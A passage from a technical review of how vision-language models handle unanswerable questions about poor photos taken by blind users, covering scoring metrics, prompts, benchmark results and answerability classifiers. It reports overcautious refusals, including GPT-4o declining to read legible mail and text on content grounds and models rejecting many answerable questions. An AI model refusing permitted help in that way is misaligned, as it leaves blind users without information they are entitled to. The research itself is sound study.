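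The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes all the cut-offs in one number, and lower is better. Joining the invented points above with straight lines gives an area of about 22%. If the confidence scores were useless, risk would be 50% at every coverage, so the area would also be 50%. Even perfect scores, which put all 50 correct answers first, would leave an area of about 15%, because half of the model's answers are wrong. The area therefore depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In this example, more than 60% of the area also comes from the 34 questions with the lowest confidence, which a careful system would decline anyway.

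### Putting a price on a wrong answer

None of these measures includes how much harm a wrong answer does. Whitehead and colleagues therefore proposed effective reliability, which gives each question a score and averages the scores:

- If the model answers and the answer is at least partly correct, the score is its VQA accuracy.
- If the model answers and the accuracy is zero, the score is −*c*, where *c* is the chosen cost of an error.
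- If the model abstains, the score is 0.

On the invented test, where answers are simply right or wrong, B's effective reliability is (47 − 19*c*)/100. C never answers, so its effective reliability is always 0. B is therefore better than C until *c* reaches 47/19, or about 2.5. Above that, a user would be better off with C. A's effective reliability is (50 − 50*c*)/100, which falls below B's when *c* passes about 0.1 and below C's when *c* passes 1.

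Whitehead and colleagues reported results at costs of 1, 10 and 100. The cost depends on what the answer is for. A mistake about the color of a shirt may do less harm than a correct answer does good, but a wrong dose of medicine could easily do more than ten times as much. A single cost for a whole dataset averages over such differences. (A developer who knows the cost can also use it to set the confidence cut-off, which is a matter for a later section.)

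Effective reliability also does not penalize abstaining. An earlier measure from outside VQA did, but Whitehead and colleagues set the penalty to zero so that a model that abstained on exactly the questions it would get wrong would have a score equal to its accuracy when answering every question. That makes the scale easy to read, but it leaves out the effort of a blind user who has to take another photo. If each abstention carried a penalty of 0.1, C would overtake B when the penalty for a wrong answer reached about 2.8 instead of 2.5.

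A partly correct answer receives no penalty. The made-up "March 17" matches one crowd worker's answer, so it scores 0.3 even if the penalty for a wrong answer is 100. A model that guesses therefore avoids the penalty whenever a crowd worker made the same guess.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, use decision utility, which gives credit for abstaining correctly:

decision utility = (correct answers + correct abstentions) ÷ all questions

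For VizWiz, Zhang and colleagues replace the number of correct answers with the sum of the answers' VQA accuracies. Wrong answers and needless abstentions both score zero, so inventing a dose scores the same as declining to read a legible label. As with VizWiz accuracy, a model can earn most of its score by abstaining, so it helps that they also report the answer score, precision and recall.

Their results show how far decision utility and effective reliability can diverge. They tested two ways of adjusting word selection in LLaVA-Mistral, a small open VLM, on 512 VizWiz questions, 166 of them unanswerable. The table gives all scores in percent and adds a system that always abstains, with its scores calculated from the formulas.

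| Version | Answer score | Abstention precision | Abstention recall | Decision utility | Effective reliability, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-VCD | 14.5 | 53.9 | 79.5 | 40.3 | −20.1 |
| IP-M3ID | 10.7 | 43.0 | 90.4 | 40.0 | −9.0 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 32.4 | 100 | 32.4 | 0 |

The IP-VCD and IP-M3ID versions of LLaVA-Mistral have nearly the same decision utility, and both score higher than always abstaining. IP-M3ID has clearly higher effective reliability than IP-VCD because it gives fewer wrong answers, but always abstaining scores higher than both. Whether these versions are worth using therefore depends on whether a correct abstention deserves credit, which can't be determined from the data.

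Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) designed the score in *TRAPSBench* to give zero to a system that always abstains or never does. Their test uses pairs of simulated physics videos, one that shows the outcome and one that doesn't. They subtract the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains from its abstention recall, count a negative result as zero, and multiply by the share of answerable questions the model gets right. B would score 47/70 × (24/30 − 10/70), or 0.44, and both A and C would score 0. The score exposes systems that can't tell the two kinds of question apart, but it gives A's 50 correct answers no more credit than C's abstentions. Many users would disagree with that if A's errors were harmless.

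### Average precision and the positive class

Some systems give a confidence score for answerability instead of a reply, and researchers usually grade these by average precision. To compute it, they sort the questions by confidence and move down the list. Whenever recall rises, they multiply the rise by the precision at that point:

average precision = sum of (increase in recall × precision at that point)

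Recall and precision refer to whichever class the researchers call positive. If that class is "unanswerable," the two metrics measure how well the system ranks unanswerable questions at the top of the list. If it is "answerable," the researchers reverse the list and measure how well the system finds answerable questions.

The invented systems don't give confidence scores, but an abstention can count as full confidence that the question is unanswerable, and an answer as zero confidence. With "unanswerable" as the positive class, B's 34 abstentions reach a recall of 80% at a precision of 70.6%. The remaining questions add the last 20% of recall at a precision of 30%. Weighting each precision by the recall it adds gives an average precision of 62.5%. With "answerable" as the positive class, the same decisions give 87.9%. A and C treat all questions alike, so their average precision equals the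 share of questions in the positive class, which is 30% for "unanswerable" and 70% for "answerable".

The published scores for VizWiz use both versions. The 71.7% that Gurari and colleagues reported in 2018 treats "not answerable" as positive. In the later VizWiz challenge, a public contest on the dataset, entrants submit their confidence that a question is "answerable". With the same mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, a random ranking would then score about 71% instead of 29%. Deuser reports 83.78% on the 2022 challenge in *Less Is More*. The 12-point difference from the 2018 result doesn't measure improvement, because the two scores treat opposite classes as positive, and neither score can be converted into the other without the full ranking.

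Average precision also doesn't show what a system would do in use. A model can rank questions almost perfectly and still answer all of them because its cut-off is in the wrong place. The metric also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

### Three ways of asking

The same model can get very different scores on the same photos depending on its instructions. Tests fall into three groups.

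The model gets the photo and the question, with no mention of abstaining. He and Chen call this direct answering and argue that it is the only fair test of whether a model abstains without being prompted to. They criticize earlier test sets for including hints that some questions might be unanswerable.

**The model is told that it may abstain.** Pramono and colleagues tell models to say "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test for household robots, includes a more specific prompt that tells the model not to guess and to abstain if important evidence is hidden, too small, blurred, cropped out or absent. Multiple-choice tests can include abstention among the options. *Dr. No* uses a version of UNK-VQA in which "Unanswerable" is one of the choices, so even a model that picks at random will sometimes abstain.

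He and Chen put this instruction before the question: "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" The model must reply yes or no, and doesn't have to answer the original question.

Wording can also matter within a group. On a test of naming dishes in photos, Zhang and colleagues changed only the wording of the instruction that allowed models to abstain, and decision utility moved by up to 9.3 points. They used separate questions to choose the best of four wordings for each model. The resulting score is reasonable for a developer who will use that wording, but it is a best case for anyone who writes their own.

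Tests that ask a question without further instructions resemble how people use a general chatbot. The developer of an app for blind people can add an instruction to every question without the user seeing it, so tests that tell the model it may abstain are closer to what a well-built app could do. Tests that ask for a yes/no judgment of whether the photo can answer the question are relevant if the app makes that check before answering. Otherwise they are a poor guide to what the model will do, because the closed models in He and Chen's test were far better at judging answerability than at abstaining when given only the question.

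### Deciding whether a reply is an abstention

A yes/no reply is easy to score, but VLMs usually write sentences. "I can't make out the label" and "Try turning the can around" are both abstentions, although neither contains the word "unanswerable". Researchers therefore usually have another language model classify each reply.

Hedged replies are the hardest to classify. Suppose a user asks what is in a jar, and the model replies, "It might be pasta sauce, but I can't read the label." Huh and colleagues would count this as an abstention. They had GPT-4 assign each sentence one or more of eight roles, such as answer, explanation or suggestion, and counted a reply as an abstention if at least one sentence expressed a failure to answer. Zhang and colleagues would count the jar reply as an answer, because they count a reply that names something specific as an answer even if it expresses uncertainty.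 Pramono and colleagues also count a hedged reply as an answer if it commits to one.

Even people often reply with both an answer and a statement that they can't answer. When the experts hired by Huh and colleagues responded to unanswerable questions, 62% of their replies contained an answer and 56% contained a statement that they couldn't answer, so at least 18% contained both.

If 6 of system B's 24 correct abstentions were hedged guesses, and all 6 guesses were wrong, B's recall would be 80% under Huh and colleagues' rule and 60% under Zhang and colleagues' rule. Switching from the first rule to the second would also lower its effective reliability, with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, from 0.28 to 0.22. Neither rule is obviously right. "It might be pasta sauce" helps someone who can open the jar and smell it, but a hedged guess at a dose could be dangerous. A separate category for hedged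 replies would keep that information but make the score less tidy.

Empty replies raise a similar problem. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 38% of the questions that came with an image. The researchers never counted an empty reply as an abstention. Doing so would have made GPT-5.5 look very cautious, even though a blind user who hears nothing can't tell whether the photo was bad or the app has crashed. But leaving out empty replies shrinks the sample. One comparison required replies both with and without the image, and only 805 of GPT-5.5's 4,751 questions were usable. The researchers warn that these are not a random sample.

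A model can also abstain correctly but give a wrong reason, which can lead a blind user to correct the wrong thing in the next photo. He and Chen therefore score each reply both on whether the model correctly chose to answer or abstain and on whether the content was right. For an abstention, the content is right if it gives a valid explanation of the missing evidence. One method they tested on Qwen2.5-VL-3B detects unanswerable questions and then makes the model begin its reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because". With this method, the model made the right decision on 81% of questions, but the content was right on only 26%, compared with 30% without the method.

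The judges make mistakes too. The GPT-4 classifier that Huh and colleagues used agreed with human annotators at a weighted F1 of 0.74, slightly below the 0.79 between annotators. Pramono and colleagues took the majority vote of three models, which all agreed on between 88% and 99.5% of replies, depending on the task and dataset. High agreement shows that the judges apply the rule consistently, but they could still make the same mistakes. These judges also read only the text, without watching the video. That is enough to detect an abstention, but a judge would need to see the photo to check a model's claim that it is blurry.

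## How current models respond to poor photos

Some poor photos still contain the answer. A sighted person can often name the soup in a blurry picture of a can, so a model that names a different soup has made an avoidable mistake. With other photos, nobody could name the soup, and the model should say so. Studies have tested models in both situations using photos taken by blind people.

### Products that sighted people could identify

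Garg and colleagues measured the avoidable mistakes. From 23,431 VizWiz photos, they kept those that contained text and that at least three of five crowd workers could describe. They then picked photos that each showed a single household product. At least four workers had seen no fault in 729 of these photos, and at least four had flagged a fault such as blur in another 1,130.

The researchers recorded each product's type, brand and variety, sometimes after searching for pictures of it online, and dropped any photo whose product they couldn't confirm. Sighted people could therefore identify every product in the test, though not always at a glance. Four VLMs described each photo, and the researchers checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. They counted a description as correct only if it gave the right type, brand and variety.

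| Faults | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| At least one | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Misframing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and misframing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
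| Blur, misframing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Any two or more | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The scores on faultless photos suggest that the models could recognize most of these products and failed because the photos were poor. But the two groups of photos show different products, and those in the poor photos may have been harder to recognize even in good photos.

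Garg and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each fault changes the odds of a correct description. For GPT-4.1, blur cut the odds by 93.8%, misframing by 91.8% and rotation by 86.8%. Odds are the ratio of correct descriptions to wrong ones, so they fall by a larger percentage than accuracy does. GPT-4.1's odds were about 61 to 1 on a faultless photo, and blur reduced them to a little under 4 to 1, which is still an accuracy of about 79%.

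A second fault did less damage than the first. GPT-4.1 was right on 71% of the photos that were both blurred and misframed, but it would have been right on only about 24% if each fault had cut the odds of a correct answer as much in combination as it did alone. Garg and colleagues suggest that further damage matters less once a photo is bad enough. Another possible reason is that some products, such as those with large, familiar logos, remain recognizable whatever the fault.

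The models also had different weaknesses. Blur hurt GPT-4.1 and Llama most, while misframing was slightly worse than blur for Gemini. Molmo's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 34.5% on rotated photos, although rotation hardly bothered the sighted workers who labeled VizWiz photos. An app could perhaps avoid many of the rotation errors by turning the photo upright before sending it to the model.

Many of the wrong descriptions were specific and plausible. GPT-4.1 correctly named a blurry can of Great Value light red kidney beans, but Gemini described it as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama as tomato soup, and Molmo as turkey chili from a brand called Honeysuckle Hill. When a 12-pack of Sprite Zero was only partly in the frame, GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero and the other three called it Pepsi.

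Small differences between photos could matter a lot. All four models failed on a blurry, sideways photo that cut off half of the "M" on a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine. Three of the four got the product right from a second photo that was also blurry and sideways but showed the whole "M".

GPT-4.1's error rate of about 25% on poor photos includes descriptions that left out the brand or variety, so it doesn't measure how often the model invented products. The prompt also told the models to avoid vague language, which pushed them to name something when they might otherwise have said "a can, but I can't read the label." Such a reply would presumably have counted as wrong anyway. The study therefore shows how often poor photos led to wrong or incomplete descriptions, but not whether the models would have abstained if given the chance.

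The study also provides little evidence about expiration dates and ingredients, which the researchers couldn't read reliably enough to score. They tested the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, and stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes.

### Abstaining on VizWiz questions in 2024

Huh and colleagues tested whether six models would abstain on their 600 VizWiz questions. The models are now long out of date, but the results give a baseline for real photos. Each model first received only the photo and the question. In a second test, the researchers also told it to abstain if it judged the question unanswerable, for example because the photo was too blurry.

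| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, no instruction | Unanswerable questions declined, with instruction | Answerable questions declined, no instruction | Answerable questions declined, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% | 88% | 26% | 36% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42% | 84% | 11% | 29% |
| BLIP-2 | 16% | 73% | 8% | 31% |
| Gemini | 14% | 51% | 2% | 17% |
| LLaVA | 14% | 74% | 2% | 20% |
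| InstructBLIP | 10% | 72% | 4% | 40% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the precision and recall that Huh and colleagues report. Without the instruction, four of the six models answered more than 80% of the unanswerable questions. The instruction helped these four a great deal, but it also made them decline more answerable questions. LLaVA went from declining one in seven unanswerable questions to declining three in four, but it also began to decline one in five answerable ones. GPT-4V was already cautious, so the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose by only 6 percentage points, while the share of answerable ones it declined rose by about 10.

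Some of the abstentions on "answerable" questions may have been reasonable, since the human experts also failed to answer some of those questions. GPT-4V's recall also includes hedged guesses.

Huh and colleagues asked 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and the experts. The blind and low-vision raters found answers from all three sources plausible, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1. Sighted raters who could see the photos scored Gemini's answers significantly lower for correctness than those from GPT-4V or the experts.

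In interviews, blind raters said that detail made an answer seem more likely to be right and that expressions of uncertainty made it seem less likely. Gemini's answers were short, but people trusted them because they rarely expressed doubt. An honest answer about a poor photo can therefore seem less reliable than an invented one. However, the raters were judging answers about other people's photos, and someone holding the actual object could sometimes notice that an answer didn't fit.

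### Two weeks of everyday use

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app to ask about their own surroundings for two weeks between October and December 2024. The app used GPT-4o to describe each photo in one sentence, and users could ask follow-up questions. The researchers gave the model no instructions about when to abstain.

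The participants made 551 diary entries, each beginning with a photo. The one-sentence descriptions were good, and 91.8% contained no invented details. The answers to follow-up questions were worse. Participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged 549 answerable from the photo.

| GPT-4o's reply to an answerable question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Correct but incomplete | 35 | 6.4% |
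| Partly or wholly false | 122 | 22.2% |
| Abstained | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question or failed to reply | 22 | 4.0% |

By the researchers' standard, all 59 abstentions were over-abstentions, so they don't show that GPT-4o recognized bad photos.

The scores also leave out GPT-4o's replies to the other 77 questions, which the photos could not answer. GPT-4o gave false information in reply to between 19.5% of all follow-up questions, if it invented no answers to those 77, and 31.8%, if it invented an answer to every one.

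Only 12% of the follow-up questions were unanswerable, compared with 28.6% of the questions in VizWiz. Newer phones may partly explain the difference. The app's design probably also mattered, because a user who heard a poor description could give up on the photo before asking anything. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that some interactions ended this way because of poor image quality.

Content rules explain many of the 59 abstentions. Requests to read text accounted for 28, and the researchers attribute most of these to GPT-4o treating the text as sensitive, so content rather than the photo caused at least 15 abstentions. The total is probably much higher, because another 15 abstentions were on requests to identify people or objects, and refusals often concerned matters such as gender.

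GPT-4o applied these restrictions unevenly. It refused to read the details on one participant's mail but read out another's letter in full, including information about his salary. One participant accidentally got around a refusal by asking the app to "Discord a man there", apparently meaning "describe".

When text was unreadable, by contrast, GPT-4o gave confident-sounding answers instead of abstaining. This app could therefore refuse to answer a blind user's question about a legible envelope, yet make up the text on a blurry label.

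Reading text was the most common request and the one with the most errors. GPT-4o gave partly or wholly false replies to 54 of 156 answerable questions about text (34.6%). It often got numbers wrong, including cooking times and a dose that it gave as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Such errors are hard to notice. Participants rated their trust in the app's information at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and their low ratings typically came after they had discovered a mistake. When one man asked whether there was blue mold on his cheese, the app said that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it.

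### Asked to answer, or asked to judge

Diary studies can't isolate why a model answered, because the photo, the question and the user's purpose all vary at once. Three controlled tests from 2026 are better at isolating the cause, and they include newer models. But none of them uses photos taken by blind people, so their results apply to blurry and badly framed photos to varying degrees.

| Test | Images | Closest match to a blind person's poor photo |
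|---|---|---|
| VAD-R | Unedited everyday photographs | Parts outside the frame (11.5% of unanswerable questions) and unreadable text (11.1%) |
| MM-AQA | Exam figures and document pages | Artificial blur, darkness, cropping and masking |
| TRAPSBench | Simulated physics videos | An object hidden behind a wall |

On VAD-R, a test with 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions, He and Chen asked each model both to answer directly and to judge, yes or no, whether the question could be answered. The averages below cover three closed and eight open models.

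| Model | Unanswerable, declined when asked to answer | Unanswerable, identified when asked to judge | Answerable, attempted when asked to answer | Answerable, accepted when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 76.8% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 100% | 90.1% |
| Closed average | 16.3% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 68.4% |
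| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 100% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 0% | 60.3% | 100% | 74.2% |
| Open average | 11.4% | 78.0% | 100% | 77.2% |

The gap between the two ways of asking was large for both open and closed models. Age and size make some difference to unprompted abstention, since the old LLaVA model never abstained and the newer Qwen models abstained on more than a fifth of the unanswerable questions. But even the best of the eleven models answered more than three-quarters of those questions. The closed models tested were the small, fast versions that their makers sell, and larger ones may do better.

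The averages do not show how widely the models differ in how often they reject answerable questions. Claude-Haiku-4.5 caught almost every unanswerable question but also rejected more than 60% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini missed about one in ten unanswerable questions and rejected one in ten answerable ones.

Suppose an app asked a model for this judgment before answering, and its users sent 100 questions, 29 of them unanswerable, as in VizWiz. If the VAD-R rates carried over, which is far from certain, Claude-Haiku-4.5 would block nearly all 29 unanswerable questions, but also about 44 answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini would block 26 of the unanswerable questions and only about 7 answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini would surely be the better choice for most users, despite its lower abstention recall.

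Qwen3.6-27B identified 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, but this score needs some caution. He and Chen used the same model to check those questions when they built the test, so its high score is not very surprising.

How often models abstain also depends on the type of question. When asked to answer, none of the eleven models abstained on more than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions, which are common in this test but rare in VizWiz. The closed models did better on questions about text, which blind users often ask. Of the 21 unanswerable questions about text and symbols, Gemini-3.8-Flash abstained on 10, Claude-Haiku-4.5 on 7 and GPT-5.4-mini on 6. These models still answered most of the questions, but their combined abstention rate of about 37% was more than twice their overall average, though 21 questions are too few for a firm comparison.

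### Missing evidence and damaged evidence

Madhusudhan and colleagues tested larger models on MM-AQA, whose unanswerable items were made by deliberately damaging exam questions and documents. Their standard prompt allowed the models to abstain but did not encourage it. A stronger version stated consequences for wrong answers.

| Model and material | Unanswerable items declined, standard prompt | Unanswerable items declined, strong prompt | Answerable items correct, standard prompt | Answerable items correct, strong prompt |
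|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exams | 1.2% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5, exams | 4.9% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, exams | 4.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17.0% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5, documents | 2.0% | 53.5% | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, documents | 3.6% | 37.9% | 58.2% | 59.8% |

Larger models also rarely abstained unless strongly prompted to. The strong prompt reduced accuracy only slightly on most answerable items, with the largest drop for GPT-5 on exam questions. But all three models still answered more than half of the unanswerable exam questions.

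Madhusudhan and colleagues then broke down Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstentions by type of damage. For this comparison they used the strong prompt and had the model reason step by step.

| What was wrong | Items | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| **Exam questions** | | |
| Parts of the figure masked or cropped away | 80 | 26.2% |
| Figure blurred, very dark or partly covered | 60 | 43.3% |
| More than one defensible answer | 48 | 45.8% |
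| Question asks for something unavailable | 65 | 78.5% |
| **Documents** | | |
| Pages hidden or relevant text masked | 354 | 86.4% |
| Numbers or tables corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
| Question about something outside the document's coverage | 54 | 64.8% |
| Contradictory information added | 85 | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to work with evidence that is degraded or contradictory. The document results fit this description fairly well, but the exam results don't. Masking and cropping remove evidence, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained less often on masked or cropped figures than on blurred or darkened ones.

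Their fuller explanation is that a model notices missing information only when the gap is obvious. A hidden page leaves a visible gap in a document, and a question about a nonexistent object is odd however good the picture is. But a cropped figure still looks like a figure, so the model answers from what remains. If this is right, misframing should be especially risky for blind users. A photo of the left half of a label looks much like any other photo of a label, and the model may fill in the rest, as the four models did with the Sprite.

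The evidence for this is indirect. The exam questions are college-level science problems, where a model may try to work out the answer without the missing part of the figure. The samples are also small, with standard errors of about 5 points for masked or cropped figures and 6 for blurred, dark or covered ones. The 43.3% combines blurred, dark and covered figures, so it isn't a result for blur alone.

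When Madhusudhan and colleagues added a separate AI agent to check each answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstention on unanswerable exam questions rose from 1.2% to 82.9% under the standard prompt, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. They got a better balance with a simpler approach, telling a single model to reason about whether the evidence was available before answering. It declined 62.8% of the unanswerable exam questions and answered 64.3% of the answerable ones correctly.

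### Hidden events and faulty questions

A model could also fail to abstain because it doesn't notice that anything is missing from the picture. Pramono and colleagues compared models' ability to notice missing visual information with their ability to notice a fault in the question. In some of their simulated videos, a wall hides the crucial event. Others stop before an unpredictable outcome, such as where a tumbling die will land. To test for faults in the question, they showed the complete video and asked something that couldn't be answered from it.

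Across 16 models, the typical model abstained about four times as often on the faulty questions as on the incomplete videos. Most of this difference comes from the videos that stop early. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 6.5% of those videos but on 54.6% of the matching faulty questions. Many of these questions had a false premise, such as a ball of a color that doesn't exist, and a model could sometimes spot the problem from the wording alone.

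The videos with a wall are more like a photo with a finger over the lens or a label facing away from the camera. Here, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 11.0% of the incomplete videos and 17.0% of the faulty questions, and GPT-5 Pro abstained on 23.7% and 28.6%. The faulty questions asked for details that nobody could observe in the video, so the wording gave fewer clues that they were faulty. The difference between the two rates was smaller mainly because the models also failed to abstain on most of the faulty questions.

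Pramono and colleagues also examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of these answers described things that were not in the video, so the models were not just drawing hasty conclusions from what they had seen. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. Qwen3-VL Think, which reasons at length, expressed doubt in 24% of the cases examined and then answered anyway. It abstained less often than the version without extended reasoning.

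Telling the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient worked well here. Averaged over the incomplete videos and the faulty questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention recall rose from 30% to 83%, while its needless abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. GPT-5 Pro's recall rose from 18% to 64%, with needless abstentions still under 2%. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, improved its recall from 43% to 76%, but it also needlessly declined 25.6% of answerable questions, up from 2.8%.

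For the best models, the instruction reduced performance on answerable questions far less than a similar instruction did on VizWiz in 2024, probably in part because models have improved. But the answerable videos are also clean simulations that show everything the model needs, so even a cautious model has little reason to decline. An answerable photo from a blind user may be blurry or tilted, or may cut off half the subject, and a model told to watch for poor evidence could easily reject it.

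## Detecting unanswerable questions with a separate classifier

The simplest way to stop a model from answering questions it should decline is to screen them out first with a small, separate classifier. The classifier reads the photo and the question and outputs a probability that the question is answerable. If the probability is above a cut-off, the app passes the question to the answering model. Otherwise, the app tells the user that the question can't be answered from the photo. The developer can train the classifier on labeled examples, such as those in VizWiz, and put it in front of any model, including a closed one that they can't retrain.

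### The 2018 baselines

Gurari and colleagues tested eight ways of predicting answerability when they published VizWiz. They scored each by average precision with "unanswerable" as the positive class, so a random ranking would score about 29%.

| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Caption matching, as its makers released it | 30.6% |
| Caption alone | 46.4% |
| Question alone | 49.0% |
| A VQA model's own probability for "unanswerable" | 56.0% |
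| Caption matching, with further training on VizWiz | 56.1% |
| Caption matching, trained only on VizWiz | 60.5% |
| Photo alone | 64.0% |
| Photo and question | 71.7% |

Caption matching was the only publicly available method at the time for detecting questions unrelated to an image. One network wrote a caption for the photo, and another compared the caption with the question. On VizWiz, the method did hardly better than chance.

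Much of the failure comes from its training data. Davis describes how researchers built it by pairing a question with a similar-looking photo that broke one of the question's assumptions, for example by showing dry ground. A method trained this way learns to notice when the question and the photo are about different things. But a blind user's question can fit the photo and still be unanswerable. The caption "a carton of milk on a table" matches a question about the milk's expiration date whether or not the date is visible. The most common question in VizWiz, "What is this?", doesn't mention anything a caption could contradict. Gurari and colleagues also point to poor photos and fingers over the lens, which the original training data lacked.

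Training on VizWiz alone doubled the score of caption matching, but the method still did worse than a classifier that saw only the photo. Captions probably omit the most useful evidence, since a captioning network can describe a blurry photo fluently without mentioning the blur.

The photo-only classifier's score of 64% means that visible defects predict a good deal about answerability. But such a classifier has to give the same score to "What color is this?" and "What is the dose?" when both are asked about the same picture of a medicine bottle. A classifier given only the question also scored well above chance, perhaps because some questions, such as those about color, require less detail in the photo than others.

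A separate, simple network trained only to predict answerability ranked the questions much better than the VQA model did. The VQA model's ranking used the probability it assigned to "unanswerable", one of the thousands of possible answers it had learned to choose among.

### Predicting why a question is unanswerable

Chiu and colleagues built two classifiers in 2020. The first took only the photo as input and predicted whether people would find its content unrecognizable. The researchers trained only two new layers on top of ResNet-152, an image network already trained on ordinary photographs. These layers turned the network's representation of the photo into a probability.

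The classifier had an average precision of 80.0% at detecting unrecognizable photos, which made up 14.8% of all photos. It caught 75.1% of them, and its F1 of 71.2% implies a precision of about 68%, so roughly a third of the photos it flagged were recognizable. A much older technique, SIFT, looks for distinctive points such as corners, which a black or badly blurred photo mostly lacks. A classifier using SIFT caught only 42.3% of the unrecognizable photos, but 87.2% of the photos it flagged were unrecognizable.

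Chiu and colleagues also wanted to save work when collecting captions. They paid workers 13.2 cents per photo, and each caption took 47 seconds on average. A perfect filter could have saved at most the $3,829 and 379 hours of work spent on photos that turned out to be unrecognizable. The real saving would be smaller because their classifier misses a quarter of those photos and someone has to label thousands of photos to train it.

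The filter didn't seem to remove much useful training data, though. The researchers trained two captioning models on the photos that passed the filter, on all the photos, and on a random sample the same size as the filtered set. They scored the models on CIDEr-D, which measures how closely captions match those written by people. One model scored 42.9 with the filtered photos, 43.6 with all the photos, and 41.9 with the random sample. The other scored 32.4 with both the filtered photos and the full set, and 30.4 with the random sample.

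The second classifier also took the question as input and used it to weight some parts of the photo more heavily than others, a technique called attention. It combined the weighted photo with the question, then output one probability that the question was unanswerable and another that the photo was unrecognizable. If the first was high and the second low, the photo probably didn't show what the user had asked about.

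The best version had an average precision of 74.0% with "unanswerable" as the positive class, slightly above the 71.7% achieved in 2018. Its average precision for "unrecognizable" was 87.7% among the unanswerable questions, about 30% of which had an unrecognizable photo. This second score does not cover detecting that a question is unanswerable, which the classifier would have to do first in practice.

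Attention helped predict answerability but not recognizability. In a simpler version of the classifier, removing attention lowered average precision for answerability from 73.6% to 67.7%, while the score for recognizability stayed at almost 87%. This makes sense because whether people can recognize a photo doesn't depend on the question. The result also suggests that the simple 2018 network made poor use of the question.

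The best version would still block many answerable questions. At a cut-off of 0.5, it caught 82.3% of the unanswerable questions with an F1 of 67.9%, which implies a precision of about 58%. Out of 100 VizWiz questions, it would block about 24 of the 29 unanswerable ones and about 17 of the 71 answerable ones.

### The VizWiz challenge

The VizWiz challenge had a separate contest for predicting answerability, scored on labels hidden from entrants. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) combined an existing text network with an existing image network in *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering*, a 2021 conference paper that they reposted in 2026. They multiplied the two networks' outputs and trained the model to produce a number near 1 for answerable questions and near 0 for unanswerable ones. Its average precision was 76.96%.

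The positive class for average precision must have been "unanswerable", even though entrants submit their confidence that a question is answerable. In the same paper, Le and colleagues report an average precision of 26.84% for a baseline, VWTest, which they describe as the best entry of 2020. About 70% of VizWiz questions are answerable, so if "answerable" were the positive class, even a ranking in exactly the wrong order would score almost 50%.

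VWTest was probably not a serious entry either. If 26.84% of the test questions were unanswerable, a system that gave every question the same score would have an average precision of 26.84%. Calling every question unanswerable would then give an F1 of 42.32%, exactly the F1 Le and colleagues report for VWTest. A 50-point lead over VWTest is therefore a less impressive result than it seems.

In 2022, Deuser and colleagues used CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its matching text similar representations. They left CLIP unchanged, joined its representations of the photo and the question, and trained only a few simple layers on top. The same layers also predicted the answer and its type, including the types "unsuitable" and "unanswerable". By comparison, the previous year's winning system for answering the questions had combined 96 models.

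| Year | Classifier | Average precision | Positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Gurari and colleagues, photo and question | 71.7% | Unanswerable |
| 2020 | Chiu and colleagues, best version | 74.0% | Unanswerable |
| 2021 | Le and colleagues | 76.96% | Unanswerable, judging by VWTest |
| 2022 | Deuser, best single model | 82.86% | Probably unanswerable |
| 2022 | Deuser, two models combined | 83.78% | Probably unanswerable |

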